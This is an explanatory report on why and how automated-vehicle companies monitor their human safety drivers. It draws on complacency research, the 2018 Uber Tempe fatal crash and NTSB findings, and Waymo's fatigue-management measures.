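# Monitoring the people who supervise automated vehicles: why companies record driver behaviour and rarely review it

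## Why people who supervise automated driving are themselves monitored

Automated driving is the use of sensors and software to steer a vehicle and control its speed. Most automated vehicles still depend on a person who watches the system and corrects its mistakes. People are poor at watching a machine that rarely fails, so companies film many of these supervisors with cameras inside the cabin and log how they use the controls. Companies do not always review these recordings. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, concluded in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) that Uber had the means to review its test drivers' behaviour but rarely did so before one of its vehicles killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

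### Who supervises, and what the work consists of

SAE International, an engineering society, grades driving automation from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5, where the vehicle needs no human driver anywhere. At Level 2, called partial automation, the system steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road at all times and remains responsible. The term "automated driving system" covers Levels 3 to 5, where hardware and software are meant to perform the whole driving task, usually within set conditions such as particular roads, speeds or weather. A system's level describes what it is meant to do, and a system under development may fall well short of that. A company testing one on public roads therefore usually puts a person behind the wheel, whose task resembles that of a private driver at Level 2.

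That employee is a vehicle operator, also known as a test driver or safety driver. The NTSB described Uber's procedures at the time of the Tempe crash, which give a fair idea of the job. After switching the system on, the operator had to monitor both the road and the system, take control in an emergency, and report unusual events on a tablet mounted in the centre of the dashboard. Uber also required operators to keep their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot just above the brake pedal, so they could take over quickly. The system changed lanes, overtook, turned and stopped at traffic lights on routes that the company had mapped in advance, so operators spent much of a shift holding this position and waiting.

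Private drivers who use partial automation have the same duty to watch and intervene, but no employer to enforce it. Some systems require hands on the wheel and others let drivers take them off on highways, but carmakers insist that drivers be ready to take control at any time with either kind, as WDBO reported in *Systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel*. Remote workers sit in an operations centre and assist vehicles that may have nobody in the driver's seat, by watching video or answering requests for help. Their only information about the road comes through the cameras and the network connection.

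In each of these arrangements, a company relies partly on a person's attention to keep the vehicle safe. It cannot infer from the outcome of a drive whether the person was paying attention, because nearly every drive ends without incident, and an operator who watches a film instead of the road will usually finish without one too. Somebody has to examine what the operator was doing during the drive.

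### Complacency and the decline of vigilance

Psychologists distinguish two ways that monitoring fails. In the vigilance decrement, people become less able to notice rare signals the longer they keep watch, which can happen even when they are trying hard. Automation complacency is poor monitoring of an automated system, typically because the system rarely fails and the person's attention shifts to something that seems to need it more. The two can be hard for an observer to tell apart because both lead to a late reaction.

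*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) is the classic demonstration of complacency. Forty people each completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they were supposed to notice any malfunction the routine missed. The percentage of malfunctions the routine detected either stayed constant, at a high or a low level, or alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people were substantially worse at noticing the routine's failures when its detection rate was constant than when it alternated.

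When monitoring was the only task, however, people detected failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the routine was. This makes the results harder to apply to cars, because a vehicle operator is supposed to have almost nothing to do except monitor. In practice, though, operators have a competing task when they use a phone or the tablet on which the company wants events reported, and a 30-minute session is a poor guide to a full shift. According to a review of the research, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, complacency affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it.

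Paradoxically, then, people monitor a system less well the more reliable it is. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge noted the underlying irony that designers install automation because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. The Rockefeller Foundation's *The endless human–machine monitoring loop of human bodies, minds and hearts* applies her passage to driverless cars. The 1993 experiment supports the paradox only in part, because it mainly compared steady with changing reliability, not good automation with bad. But as a driving system improves, its failures become rarer, so its performance looks steadier to the driver, who has fewer reasons to look up.

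If supervisors miss more errors as a system improves, much of the safety gain can be lost. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a system makes one dangerous error every 1,000 miles and its supervisor misses 5 percent of them. One error then goes uncorrected every 20,000 miles. Engineers reduce the error rate to one every 10,000 miles, but the supervisor now misses 20 percent. One error then goes uncorrected every 50,000 miles, so the system is ten times better but supervised driving is only two and a half times better. If the supervisor missed half of the errors, one would again go uncorrected every 20,000 miles, the same rate as before the system improved.

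The AAA Foundation (2023), a US traffic safety research body, found that drivers on real roads paid significantly less attention to driving under partial automation after six weeks of getting used to it, at least in the simpler driving environment.

For *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) lent 2020 Tesla Model 3 cars for a month to 14 people who had never used partial automation. Tesla's system, Autopilot, used small turning forces on the wheel to infer that the driver's hands were on it. If it registered none for a while, it displayed a visual reminder. If the driver still did nothing, it added sounds, and finally slowed the car and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. The participants drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 of these alert sequences.

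Between the first week and the fourth, the estimated rate of sequences that ended at the first reminder rose by 26 percent, from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while the rate of escalated alerts fell by 64 percent, from 4.2 to 1.5. Drivers had learned the timing of the alerts. In the seconds around first-stage reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points and the share spent looking off the road rose by 9 points. Drivers also took their hands off again about a second sooner once an alert had stopped. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit, funded the analysis. Its president, David Harkey, said in IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that people will nudge the wheel every few seconds if they learn that this is what paying attention means.

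The sample of fourteen people was small, and they were new to both the car and Autopilot. A companion trial, in which 29 volunteers drove a Volvo for four weeks, had similar but less clear-cut results. IIHS reported that all three groups in the trial ate, groomed themselves or used devices more often with partial automation on than without it. Two of the groups grew more distracted in the second half of the month. The third hardly changed, but its members were already distracted more than 30 percent of the time they used the system.

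*Operational Evaluation of a Pre-Production L2 System HMI* (2025) found that drivers responded quickly to attention reminders, with no sign that they grew used to the alerts and stopped heeding them. It covers 14 months and 354,768 miles of driving with a Level 2 system not yet on sale, a far longer record than the Tesla one. This counts against the fear that people learn to ignore warnings, but it doesn't show what they do when no warning is sounding. The Tesla drivers also answered reminders promptly all month, putting a hand back on the wheel after 2.6 seconds on average, while the time they spent disengaged around the reminders went up. Quick responses to reminders therefore don't establish how far oversight can offset complacency.

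### What companies record, and two uses for it

A cabin camera can record the driver's face, where they are looking and what they are holding. The vehicle's computers add telemetry, which covers speed, steering, braking, every alert and each time the driver took over. Mueller and colleagues combined all of this, using cameras aimed at the driver's face, the driver's seat, the display and the road ahead, and matching the video to vehicle data 30 times a second. A car's attention checks may not use its cabin camera. The Teslas in the study had a factory-fitted camera facing the driver, but Autopilot at that time monitored attention only through the steering wheel.

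Companies can use data on driver behaviour during the drive or after it. During the drive, a driver monitoring system, which consists of a camera or sensor with software, can give a real-time alert, a warning issued while the driver is inattentive. After the drive, a person or software can examine the recorded video or telemetry, which is called retrospective review.

When a driver has looked down for several seconds at highway speed, only an alert can help in time, since a manager's comment the following week comes too late. But alert software infers attention from a proxy, such as steering force or gaze direction, which it compares with a threshold, and a driver can meet that threshold without paying attention. Mueller and colleagues counted 126 alerts that drivers silenced by moving the wheel with a knee or some other part of the body. Alerts also go to drivers who are already holding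 the wheel. In 52 percent of the first-stage alerts where the video showed the hands clearly enough to judge, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel beforehand. Cameras that track gaze reduce some of these errors, but they also rely on thresholds and timers.

A reviewer with the video can see a driver's knee on the steering wheel, and can also see a phone, which a steering sensor cannot detect. With a month of records, the reviewer can find patterns that no single alert reveals. One of the 14 Tesla drivers accounted for 12 of the study's 16 lockouts. Each lockout ended with the trip, so this driver regained full access to Autopilot on the next one. Only someone who compared the trips would have noticed that the same driver was repeatedly locked out.

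Reviewing footage also has limits. The researchers could not code glances in 1,229 of 3,786 first-stage cases, or in 11 of the 16 lockouts, because darkness or sunglasses hid the driver's eyes. Footage may therefore be least useful for some of the drives that a safety manager would most want to understand.

### The six steps of a review

Retrospective review protects people on the road only when a company carries out six steps in order.

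1. Record the supervisor as well as the road, and keep the files long enough for somebody to use them.
2. Select what to examine. A hundred operators on eight-hour shifts produce 800 hours of cabin video a day, which would occupy a hundred full-time viewers at normal speed. A company can spot-check, which means sampling recordings without any prior sign of trouble, or it can run event-triggered reviews, which start from a signal such as hard braking, a gaze alert or a colleague's report. Triggers save labour but miss quiet inattention. Mueller and colleagues, who selected footage around alerts, acknowledge that they did not examine how disengagement developed over whole trips.
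3. Look at the selected material. This takes staff time, or software that can do the job.
4. Judge whether it shows a problem. Reviewers need a standard for this, for instance how long a downward glance may last or whether a hand resting on the wheel counts as holding it. They also need a check on their own consistency. In the Tesla study a second annotator went over 30 percent of the coded segments, and a lead annotator another 10 percent.
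5. Act on the judgement. The line manager, the person responsible for the operators, might talk to the operator, arrange retraining, change the shift pattern or take the operator off the road. If many people show the same habit, the better remedy may be a change to the alerts or to the task.
6. Check that the action worked, by examining later recordings of the same person or of the whole group.

The chain fails if any step is missing. If a company records its operators but does not select footage for review, nobody watches the recordings until after a crash. If a reviewer sees an operator holding a phone and tells no one, nothing changes on the next shift. A manager who reprimands the operator but never checks again cannot know whether the operator has stopped using the phone or is just keeping it out of the camera's view.

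Someone inside the company has to be responsible for these steps, and a safety management system is one way to assign them. It is an organisation-wide procedure for finding risks, controlling them and checking that the controls work. The version the NTSB urged Uber to finish implementing includes safety policy, safety risk management, safety assurance and safety promotion.

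## Uber in Tempe, 2018: cameras in every car and few reviews

Uber tested its automated cars in Tempe with a camera pointed at each operator, but line managers seldom watched the footage, and the company had no safety management system that assigned anyone to watch it. The test site belonged to the Advanced Technologies Group, the division Uber set up in 2015 to develop automated driving. After the fatal crash, federal investigators published findings on how the division managed its operators and how the car behaved.

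### The crash

Shortly before 10 p.m. on Sunday 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo XC90 controlled by Uber's automated driving system was travelling north on Mill Avenue at about 45 mph. Rafaela Vasquez, the 44-year-old vehicle operator, was alone in the car and on her second lap of an 11.2-mile test route. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road, nearly 400 feet from the closest crosswalk.

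According to the NTSB's reconstruction, the car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet. The software never recognised her as a pedestrian. It reclassified her several times, as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and with each change it dropped its record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Uber had also not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. With 1.2 seconds left, it detected an imminent collision, then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had built in this pause because it worried that false alarms would cause violent and needless manoeuvres. It relied on the operator to step in during the pause, but the car did not alert her until 0.2 seconds before impact.

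Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking might have helped, but they switched off whenever Uber's system was on because both companies considered the systems incompatible. That left the operator as the only remaining safeguard in the car. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, and its emergency braking avoided her in 17 of them.

The cabin video shows Vasquez looking down towards the bottom of the centre console from about 6 seconds before impact until about 1 second before. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. By then the car had been moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and she had spent 34 percent of that time looking at the same low spot. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the first lap, 23.5 minutes before the crash, on the same section of Mill Avenue where the crash happened. In the last three minutes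 or so she looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least 3 seconds.

Records from a streaming service explain at least part of this. Vasquez's streaming account played a television show continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., which covers all her time on public roads. She told investigators that she had been using the dashboard tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log contained no such interaction. Fox News reported that her lawyers later claimed that, while the show was playing, she was looking at the messaging app Uber's employees used. The cabin video cannot settle this because the bottom of the console was out of the camera's view. It does show that her eyes were off the road for a third of the drive, which a reviewer would have needed to notice first. Uber would then have needed to discipline or retrain her if she was watching television, or change how it contacted her if she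 was reading work messages at 45 mph.

The NTSB examined whether an attentive operator could have stopped in time. When the radar first detected Herzberg, the car was still finishing a bend, where drivers do not usually look outside their own lane, so even a careful driver might have missed her. The car reached the straight 3.9 seconds before impact and 243 feet from the crash site, just as she entered the lane to its left. Using braking tests on the same road, investigators calculated that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that moment, or within 3.5 seconds of the first radar detection, would have stopped short of her. They rounded this to between 2 and 4 seconds in which to see her and respond, while Vasquez had about one second.

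### How Uber checked on its operators

At the time of the crash, the Tempe site had 254 vehicle operators, 16 line managers and 40 cars, or about 16 operators to each line manager, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Factual Report*, a supporting document from the same investigation. Operators worked in ten teams, the earliest starting at 5 a.m. and the latest finishing at 3.30 a.m. At the end of every shift, they attended a debrief with a line manager that usually lasted 10 to 15 minutes. Managers could have used these debriefs to go over a clip of the shift with the operator.

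Uber banned drivers from using a hand-held device in a test vehicle, covered the ban in the first phase of training, and hung posters about it next to the drivers' lounge in Tempe. Its disciplinary scheme had three levels. The lowest, "negligence", included clipping a kerb and led to retraining. The second, "serious", included speeding and running a red light. A first infraction at this level might lead to retraining, but a further infraction within 90 days could lead to dismissal. The highest, "critical", included drug use, reckless driving and any physical use of a phone while operating a test vehicle, and the stated penalty was dismissal.

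By its own account, Uber rarely checked whether operators obeyed the ban. It told the NTSB that managers picked cabin videos at random to check whether operators followed company policy, but also that they usually did so only after someone had reported a possible infraction. The second statement undercuts the first, because a check prompted by a report is event-triggered rather than random. Line managers also said that they rarely looked at the videos. Uber could not document how often anyone had done so, because it kept a record only when a check found an infraction.

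Between April 2017 and February 2018, reviewers of cabin video identified 18 operators who had broken the phone policy. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine. The disciplinary scheme required dismissal for all 18, though the separate phone policy was looser, allowing discipline "up to and including termination". The files the NTSB describes contain no explanation of why nine kept their jobs. First offences, brief glances and a shortage of trained staff are possible reasons.

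The 18 cases show that cabin video could reveal phone use and that Uber knew its operators were using phones. They cannot be turned into a rate, because nobody knows how many checks found nothing. Phone use was rampant among the people reviewed if managers made 30 checks, but rare if they made 3,000. Even a known rate would not describe the whole workforce, because most checks followed a report, which made the people reviewed more likely than their colleagues to have done something wrong. Uber had caught 18 people with a few checks, so it had good reason to make more.

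Uber's staff regularly reviewed segments of video from the eleven cameras that faced the road, because the engineers needed that footage to improve the software. So the company could store, select and watch recordings when a team depended on them, but no team depended on the cabin footage in the same way.

Investigators found no evidence that anyone at Uber had looked at video of Vasquez before the crash. Her line manager did not mention reviewing any, no colleague had reported her, and her disciplinary file was empty. She had driven the crash route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber gave her an award for overall performance in the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative. A manager could score all three without watching any video. Uneventful laps reassure an operator, and a record with no reported problems reassures an employer in the same way.

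Whether a review would have caught the operator depends on how she behaved on earlier shifts, which the crash recording doesn't show. If she had looked down as often on other nights, a reviewer who watched ten minutes chosen at random would have seen her looking down for more than three minutes on average. On the night of the crash, the camera also recorded her taking a phone from her backpack and putting it at the bottom of the console, about 15 minutes before the drive began and while the car was still in the garage. This was a more obvious sign, but a reviewer who watched only the drive would have had to infer from her eyes that she was using a phone.

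Uber was just as lax about checks that required no viewing of footage, so the volume of footage (discussed in a later section) cannot be the whole reason it neglected to review the recordings. Its drug policy called for tests before employment, at random and after any crash. Vasquez never took one, though her line manager reached the scene soon after the collision and could have asked her to. Uber had no safety division for its test operations, and the head of operations also served as safety manager, without experience in safety management.

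### From two operators to one

When Vasquez started in the summer of 2017, each test car carried two people. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road. The other, in the front passenger seat, followed the car's path on a laptop and noted anything unusual. In September and October, Uber merged the two jobs. It had fitted the cars with a tablet that made note-taking simpler, and it told the NTSB that one person could now do both, which allowed it to put more cars on the road. Vasquez began working alone on 25 October.

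The NTSB accepted that the tablet had simplified note-taking but concluded that the change made the work harder overall, because the sole operator now had to look away from the road to use the tablet. The change also removed a second person who might have spotted a hazard and whose presence reminded the driver of her duties.

Removing the second operator probably also meant fewer reports of rule-breaking, though this is an inference from how Uber ran its reviews and not something investigators established. Uber encouraged operators to report colleagues who broke the rules, and such reports usually prompted its spot-checks. The person in the next seat was best placed to report a driver for watching a phone. Uber emptied that seat but still relied on reports to decide whose video to watch. In November 2017 it also stopped carrying passengers in its test cars, so no customer could complain either.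 Vasquez worked for nearly five months with no one else in the car, and almost nobody opened the camera footage.

The inference has weak points. Colleagues who share long shifts may be reluctant to inform on each other, and nobody reported Vasquez during her months in two-person crews. She may also have behaved better with company, in which case there was nothing to report. Monthly counts of reports before and after October 2017 would help settle this, but the published figure of 18 violators is a single total for the whole period. Whichever explanation is right, Uber needed more retrospective review once its operators were driving alone, and the NTSB judged that removing the second operator made the poor oversight more harmful.

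### A warning five days earlier

One manager at Uber had already asked the company to bring back the second operator. On 13 March 2018 Robbie Miller, who worked in the group that ran the road tests, emailed Eric Meyhofer, the head of the division, and six other executives and lawyers. Miller wrote that the test cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", usually because of poor behaviour by the operator or the technology. The Information, a technology news outlet, published the email that December.

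*Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) quotes the former manager as saying that a car was damaged "nearly every other day in February". It also reports his complaint that operators were rarely fired for repeated infractions and that several seemed to lack proper vetting or training. According to SiliconANGLE (2018), he also claimed that operators often did not pay attention. Smart Cities Dive noted that some incidents were not promptly investigated, including one in which a car drove on the pavement. The former manager proposed putting a co-driver back in each vehicle, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018).

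Some of Miller's account is hard to reconcile with Uber's records. The company gave the NTSB a list of 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode over about 18 months, excluding the fatal one. In 33 of them, another vehicle struck the test car. The test car hit something in only two. In one it struck a bent bollard, and in the other it struck a parked car after the operator swerved away from oncoming traffic. The list averages about two incidents a month, but Miller described a dozen or more in February alone. He may have been counting scrapes in manual driving and damage too minor for the list, or the list may have been incomplete. His complaint about lenient discipline fits the record better, because Uber kept half of the operators it caught using phones.

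Miller left Uber the same month. After the crash, the company said that its internal safety review had covered the points in his email. The five days between the email and the crash were too few to retrain a workforce, but a company can ground its cars or put a second person in them within that time. The email matters here mainly because it shows that senior staff had been told in writing, before the crash, that the operators' conduct was a problem and that the company was too slow to act on it.

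### Who caused the crash

According to the NTSB, regular review of the cabin videos could have uncovered serious violations such as phone use, shown whether operators followed procedures such as keeping their hands just above the wheel, and helped managers coach operators to stay attentive in a job that makes attention drift. The last two uses would have been valuable even if no operator had touched a phone. They also depend less on which footage a reviewer happens to watch, since hand position can be checked in any minute of any drive, while an operator may pick up a phone only occasionally.

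The Board found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to watch the road and the automated driving system "because she was visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal ...". It also found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks inadequately, overseeing operators ineffectively and doing too little about automation complacency, all of which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, with methamphetamine in her blood, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing. Bruce Landsberg, the Board's vice chairman, complained in a separate statement that nobody had been watching the cameras to see whether operators obeyed the phone rule.

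Marc Green, who writes on human error and has worked as an expert witness, objects to this ranking. In *Death By Uber 4*, he argues that the Board named Vasquez's lapse as the cause even though it agreed that people are bad at watching reliable automation and that Uber had put her in exactly that position. She had learned from dozens of uneventful laps that looking away was safe. Uber had months to foresee this and the money and expertise to prevent it, while she had a few seconds. Green suspects that investigators tend to pick whichever person had the last chance to change the outcome, and he cites a 2009 study of 27 accidents, 26 of which the Board had attributed to a human. He adds that timing alone would not single out Vasquez, because Herzberg's crossing and the software's failure came just as late.

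Much of this is persuasive. Uber had caught 18 of the operator's colleagues with phones, which suggests that the conditions of the job mattered more than one person's character. The formal wording also encourages readers to treat the operator as the culprit, although the Board states at the front of the report that it does not assign fault or blame. But the Board addressed all six of its recommendations to Uber, government bodies or the association of state motor vehicle administrators, rather than to operators. Green also claims that the Board left out the software's failure even as a contributing factor. The Board did not list it as one, but it did list Uber's poor assessment of risk, and in a separate finding it criticised the company for not managing the system's inability to recognise Herzberg.

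Complacency explains drifting attention better than it explains a decision to stream a television show. Vasquez had her phone in place before she left the garage, and the NTSB called her 26.5-second look a clear example of deliberate distraction. Earlier laps may well have made the decision feel harmless, as Green would argue, but it was still voluntary. She could have avoided the worst of the risk simply by obeying the phone ban, even if no rule could have kept her alert for a whole shift.

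Green's boldest claim is that the operator's looking away had no effect on the outcome, because hardly anyone in her position would have avoided Herzberg. The evidence on visibility leaves some room for doubt. Four days after the crash, a police officer driving the same car could see a colleague in dark clothing from 637 feet, but he was going 5 mph in a test set up for that purpose. A driver going 44 mph who was not expecting anyone in the road would have had about two seconds after leaving the bend to notice Herzberg, understand what she was doing and brake hard, and some drivers would have failed to do so.

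But Green is inconsistent about how many normal drivers would have hit the pedestrian, writing "some" at the start and "many or most" by the end. His claim about operators assumes that automation has already made them less attentive, whereas the NTSB asked what an attentive operator could have done, so they are partly answering different questions. The NTSB also made a more modest claim, that an attentive operator would "likely" have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. To show that where the operator was looking made no difference, Green would have to rule out even late braking that slowed the car.

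Green also argues that Vasquez could expect the car to ask her to take over in good time, as a Level 3 system should. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article from the Arizona State Law Journal, likewise treats the car as Level 3, and asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly. But the NTSB regarded the system as a prototype intended for Level 4, and Uber's procedures made the operator responsible for spotting emergencies herself. After so many laps, it may have been natural for Vasquez to expect a timely warning, but that expectation did not come from Uber.

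Green and the Board hardly differ on oversight. Green counts the failure to review operators' videos among the ways Uber "set Ms. Vasquez up to fail", and the Board found that this failure contributed to the crash. They disagree about how to rank the causes, but a company that wants to prevent another crash has to address both operators' phone use and the failure to review their videos.

### The prosecution

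Only the operator faced criminal charges. Prosecutors in Yavapai County took over the decision on whether to charge Uber from Maricopa County, where Tempe lies, because of a potential conflict of interest (KPBS, 2019). In a letter of 4 March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Sullivan Polk, said she had found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Her office gave no further reasons, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). By then Uber had settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona test programme (Meyer, 2019).

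That decision came eight months before the NTSB published its findings on Uber's oversight. No one can know whether those findings would have changed the prosecutor's mind. It is far from clear that a company commits a crime by rarely reviewing its own videos, and safety investigators can name a contributing factor without proving it to the standard of a criminal trial.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The offence was an "undesignated" felony, which a court could later reduce to a misdemeanour. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury heard Green's argument that the job had made her inattention predictable, or the defence's account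 of which screen she was looking at. The case therefore did not settle how much of the blame belonged to the people who designed her job.

### What Uber changed

Uber grounded its test cars after the crash and commissioned an internal and an external safety review. It resumed testing on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Each car again carried two operators, now called "mission specialists". The one behind the wheel only watched the road and took over when necessary. The other handled the tablet and served as a second observer. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, and Uber removed the one-second pause from its own software.

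New cabin cameras tracked where the driver was looking. If the driver looked away from the road for several seconds, a chime sounded and the system sent a report to the line manager, who examined the video and decided whether to act. Uber told the NTSB that it used the system as a coaching tool. In a letter to Congress, Uber (2020) said that the notifications went to a "remote monitoring team" for review and action. The company may have changed the arrangement, or the two descriptions may be of the same people. The difference matters because a dedicated team has time to look at every report, while a line manager has to fit them around other work.

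Such a system would almost certainly have reacted to Vasquez's 26.5-second look on the first lap of the Tempe drive. She would have heard a chime, and her line manager would have had a report more than 20 minutes before the car hit Herzberg. It is less certain that the system would have caught her shorter looks. Of the 23 in the final minutes, 16 lasted under 3 seconds, and an operator who learned the threshold could keep below it, much as the Tesla drivers in the study by Mueller and colleagues learned the timing of their alerts.

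This is still event-triggered review, but software has replaced colleagues as the source of reports. That greatly improves coverage, because colleagues can get tired or feel loyal to a workmate. But a line manager who watches only what the software flags will miss whatever it fails to detect, such as hands resting in the operator's lap. The external review had recommended broader checks on operators, periodic and unannounced, which would have tested the software as well as the operators.

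After the crash, Uber also made the job less demanding by cutting the maximum driving time per shift from 10 hours to 4. Operators now had to take a break or change seats after 2 hours, whereas previously a break was compulsory only after 4.5 hours. Uber told Congress that it aimed for operators to spend roughly half their working time out of the vehicle. It put the phone and disciplinary policies into separate documents that each operator had to acknowledge, and revamped its anonymous system for reporting safety concerns, with protection against retaliation.

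Uber moved responsibility for all this to a new safety department under a manager with long experience in the field. The operational safety and operator training teams moved there from the operations department, so the staff who checked on operators no longer reported to managers who needed test miles. Uber also began to build a safety management system, though in May 2019 its head of operational safety expected full implementation to take four or five years.

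The NTSB said that these changes began to address the deficiencies, and the evidence available in November 2019 supported little more than that. Uber had changed the staffing, cameras, shifts, speed and route all at once, so even a clean safety record afterwards could not have shown which change was responsible. A better test of the oversight would have been to measure internally how often the chime sounded per hour of driving, how many of the reports somebody opened, and whether the same operators kept setting it off.

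## Waymo: watching test drivers for fatigue

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, began as Google's self-driving car project in 2009 and was filming the people who supervised its cars by 2012. Partly because of footage from an early trial, it stopped designing cars that depend on a driver's attention. It still needed test drivers, and one reportedly fell asleep on a freeway in 2018. In 2022 Waymo published a detailed scheme for keeping test drivers alert. A company that followed it would avoid several of the gaps in Uber's oversight.

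### Google's trial with its own employees

In autumn 2012 Google let employees from outside the project use its automated Lexus cars for the freeway part of their commute. They merged by hand, settled into a lane and switched the system on. The volunteers promised in writing to pay attention at all times and knew they were on camera, according to Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015). Business Insider reported that Google also warned them they would lose the car if the cameras showed them ignoring instructions.

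These measures did not keep the volunteers attentive. One, travelling at 65 mph, turned around to search the back seat for a laptop to charge his phone. *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* (Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues, 2022), which sets out the company's later scheme, reports that some participants slept at the wheel for extended periods, despite two hours of training. Every participant was clearly inattentive at some point. Drives of more than 30 minutes contained incautious behaviour 66 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for drives under 15 minutes.

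Part of that difference arises because a longer drive leaves more time for a lapse. If 11 percent of ten-minute drives contained a lapse and the risk per minute never changed, about 37 percent of forty-minute drives would contain one. The reported 66 percent is well above that, so people probably became less careful as a drive went on. But the paper does not give the number of participants or the average length of the drives, and the people with long commutes may have differed from the rest.

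In 2017 John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, showed reporters videos of test users napping, putting on make-up and handling their phones at up to 56 mph, according to Reuters' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature*. Krafcik said that people who had stopped watching found it hard to take over because they no longer knew what was happening around them. Arab News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* reports that the company abandoned the handover design a couple of days after the napping incident. Waymo's 2015 account of the decision mentions a laptop but not the napping, and also cites the wish to serve people who cannot drive.

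Google's staff watched the cabin footage from this trial, judged the behaviour dangerous and acted on it, which Uber later failed to do in Tempe. They changed the product instead of just disciplining the volunteers, which made sense because every participant had lapsed.

### The 2018 crash and the changes that followed

In June 2018, three months after the Tempe crash, a Waymo minivan hit the median of a freeway near the company's office in Mountain View, California. The Information first reported the crash, and Quartz's *Waymo's self-driving car crashed because its human driver fell asleep* relays its account. The test driver was alone and appeared to doze off after about an hour on the road. He accidentally touched the accelerator, which switched off the automated system, and then did not take the wheel. A bell signalled that the car was in manual mode and another alert sounded, but he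 responded to neither. The crash roused him, and he drove back to the office. Nobody was hurt, and he no longer works for Waymo.

Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Self-Driving Car Crashed After Driver Dozed Off Back In June* attributes the account to unnamed sources, some of whom said they had seen video. Waymo confirmed moderate damage to a tyre and the bumper, and said it was constantly improving its practices on driver attentiveness.

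Waymo responded by putting two people in each car on night shifts. Someone at a company meeting asked whether drivers were on the road too long and was told that drivers could take a break whenever they needed one. This is a weak safeguard, because a drowsy person may not notice that they need one.

That autumn, Waymo also put test drivers back behind the wheel of its most advanced prototypes, after about a year of generally sitting in the passenger or back seat, The Information reported. It added co-drivers to daytime shifts and began installing cameras to monitor fatigue, according to Engadget's *Waymo reportedly returns safety drivers to its autonomous cars* (2018). These steps would not have addressed every recent incident. Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) describes a collision in which a test driver, evidently awake and watching the traffic, saw another car move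 abruptly towards the Waymo vehicle and took control, and a motorcyclist was injured.

The Information also described control rooms where Waymo teams monitored the test cars' every move. Some workers, known as "guardian angels", could press a button to stop a car. It is unclear from this description whether the workers in these rooms could see the test drivers' faces. Waymo employed one guardian for five months in 2018, although he had earlier admitted in court to trying to disrupt California's power grid. It then fired him and told some employees he was a safety risk. A company that relies on remote monitors evidently has to vet them as well as the drivers.

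### How the 2022 framework detects fatigue

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) briefly mentions a fatigue management programme for the company's vehicle operators. The 2022 paper sets out twenty countermeasures for use before, during and after a drive. Some aim to prevent fatigue. New drivers learn to recognise its signs and work in pairs before they qualify to work alone. When shift times have to change, Waymo moves them later rather than earlier, for example by two hours a day, because this disturbs sleep less.

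Once a shift is under way, several signals can lead to an intervention.

| Signal | Immediate response | Who follows it up |
|---|---|---|
| Driver reports a sleepiness of 6 or more on a 9-point scale | Driver considers an extra break, then repeats the survey | Line manager |
| Cabin camera software detects fatigue or distraction | Alert, such as a tone, seat vibration and flashing light | Several remote raters |
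| Remote rater sees high fatigue during a routine check | Line manager contacts the driver | Further raters |
| Driver fails two short in-car tasks | Call from support staff, live video or an audible alert | Support staff |
| Driver gives no input after the car switches to manual control | A second alert | Support staff, if the driver still does not respond |

The survey depends on drivers answering honestly, so Favaro and colleagues advise employers not to use it to measure performance. A driver who expected a bad mark for being sleepy would have a reason to claim to be alert. The researchers also suggest giving tired drivers useful work off the road, so that they don't lose the shift by admitting fatigue.

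The in-car tasks start when the driver has had little to do for a certain time or distance. The car might ask about driving conditions, and the driver would answer with a button on the steering wheel. Drivers may ignore any task if safety requires it. Those who have recently missed tasks or responded slowly may get more of them. The timing can also vary so that experienced drivers cannot learn it. The Tesla drivers in the study by Mueller and colleagues had learned the timing of their alerts. The tasks make people more alert only briefly, so the car has to keep repeating them.

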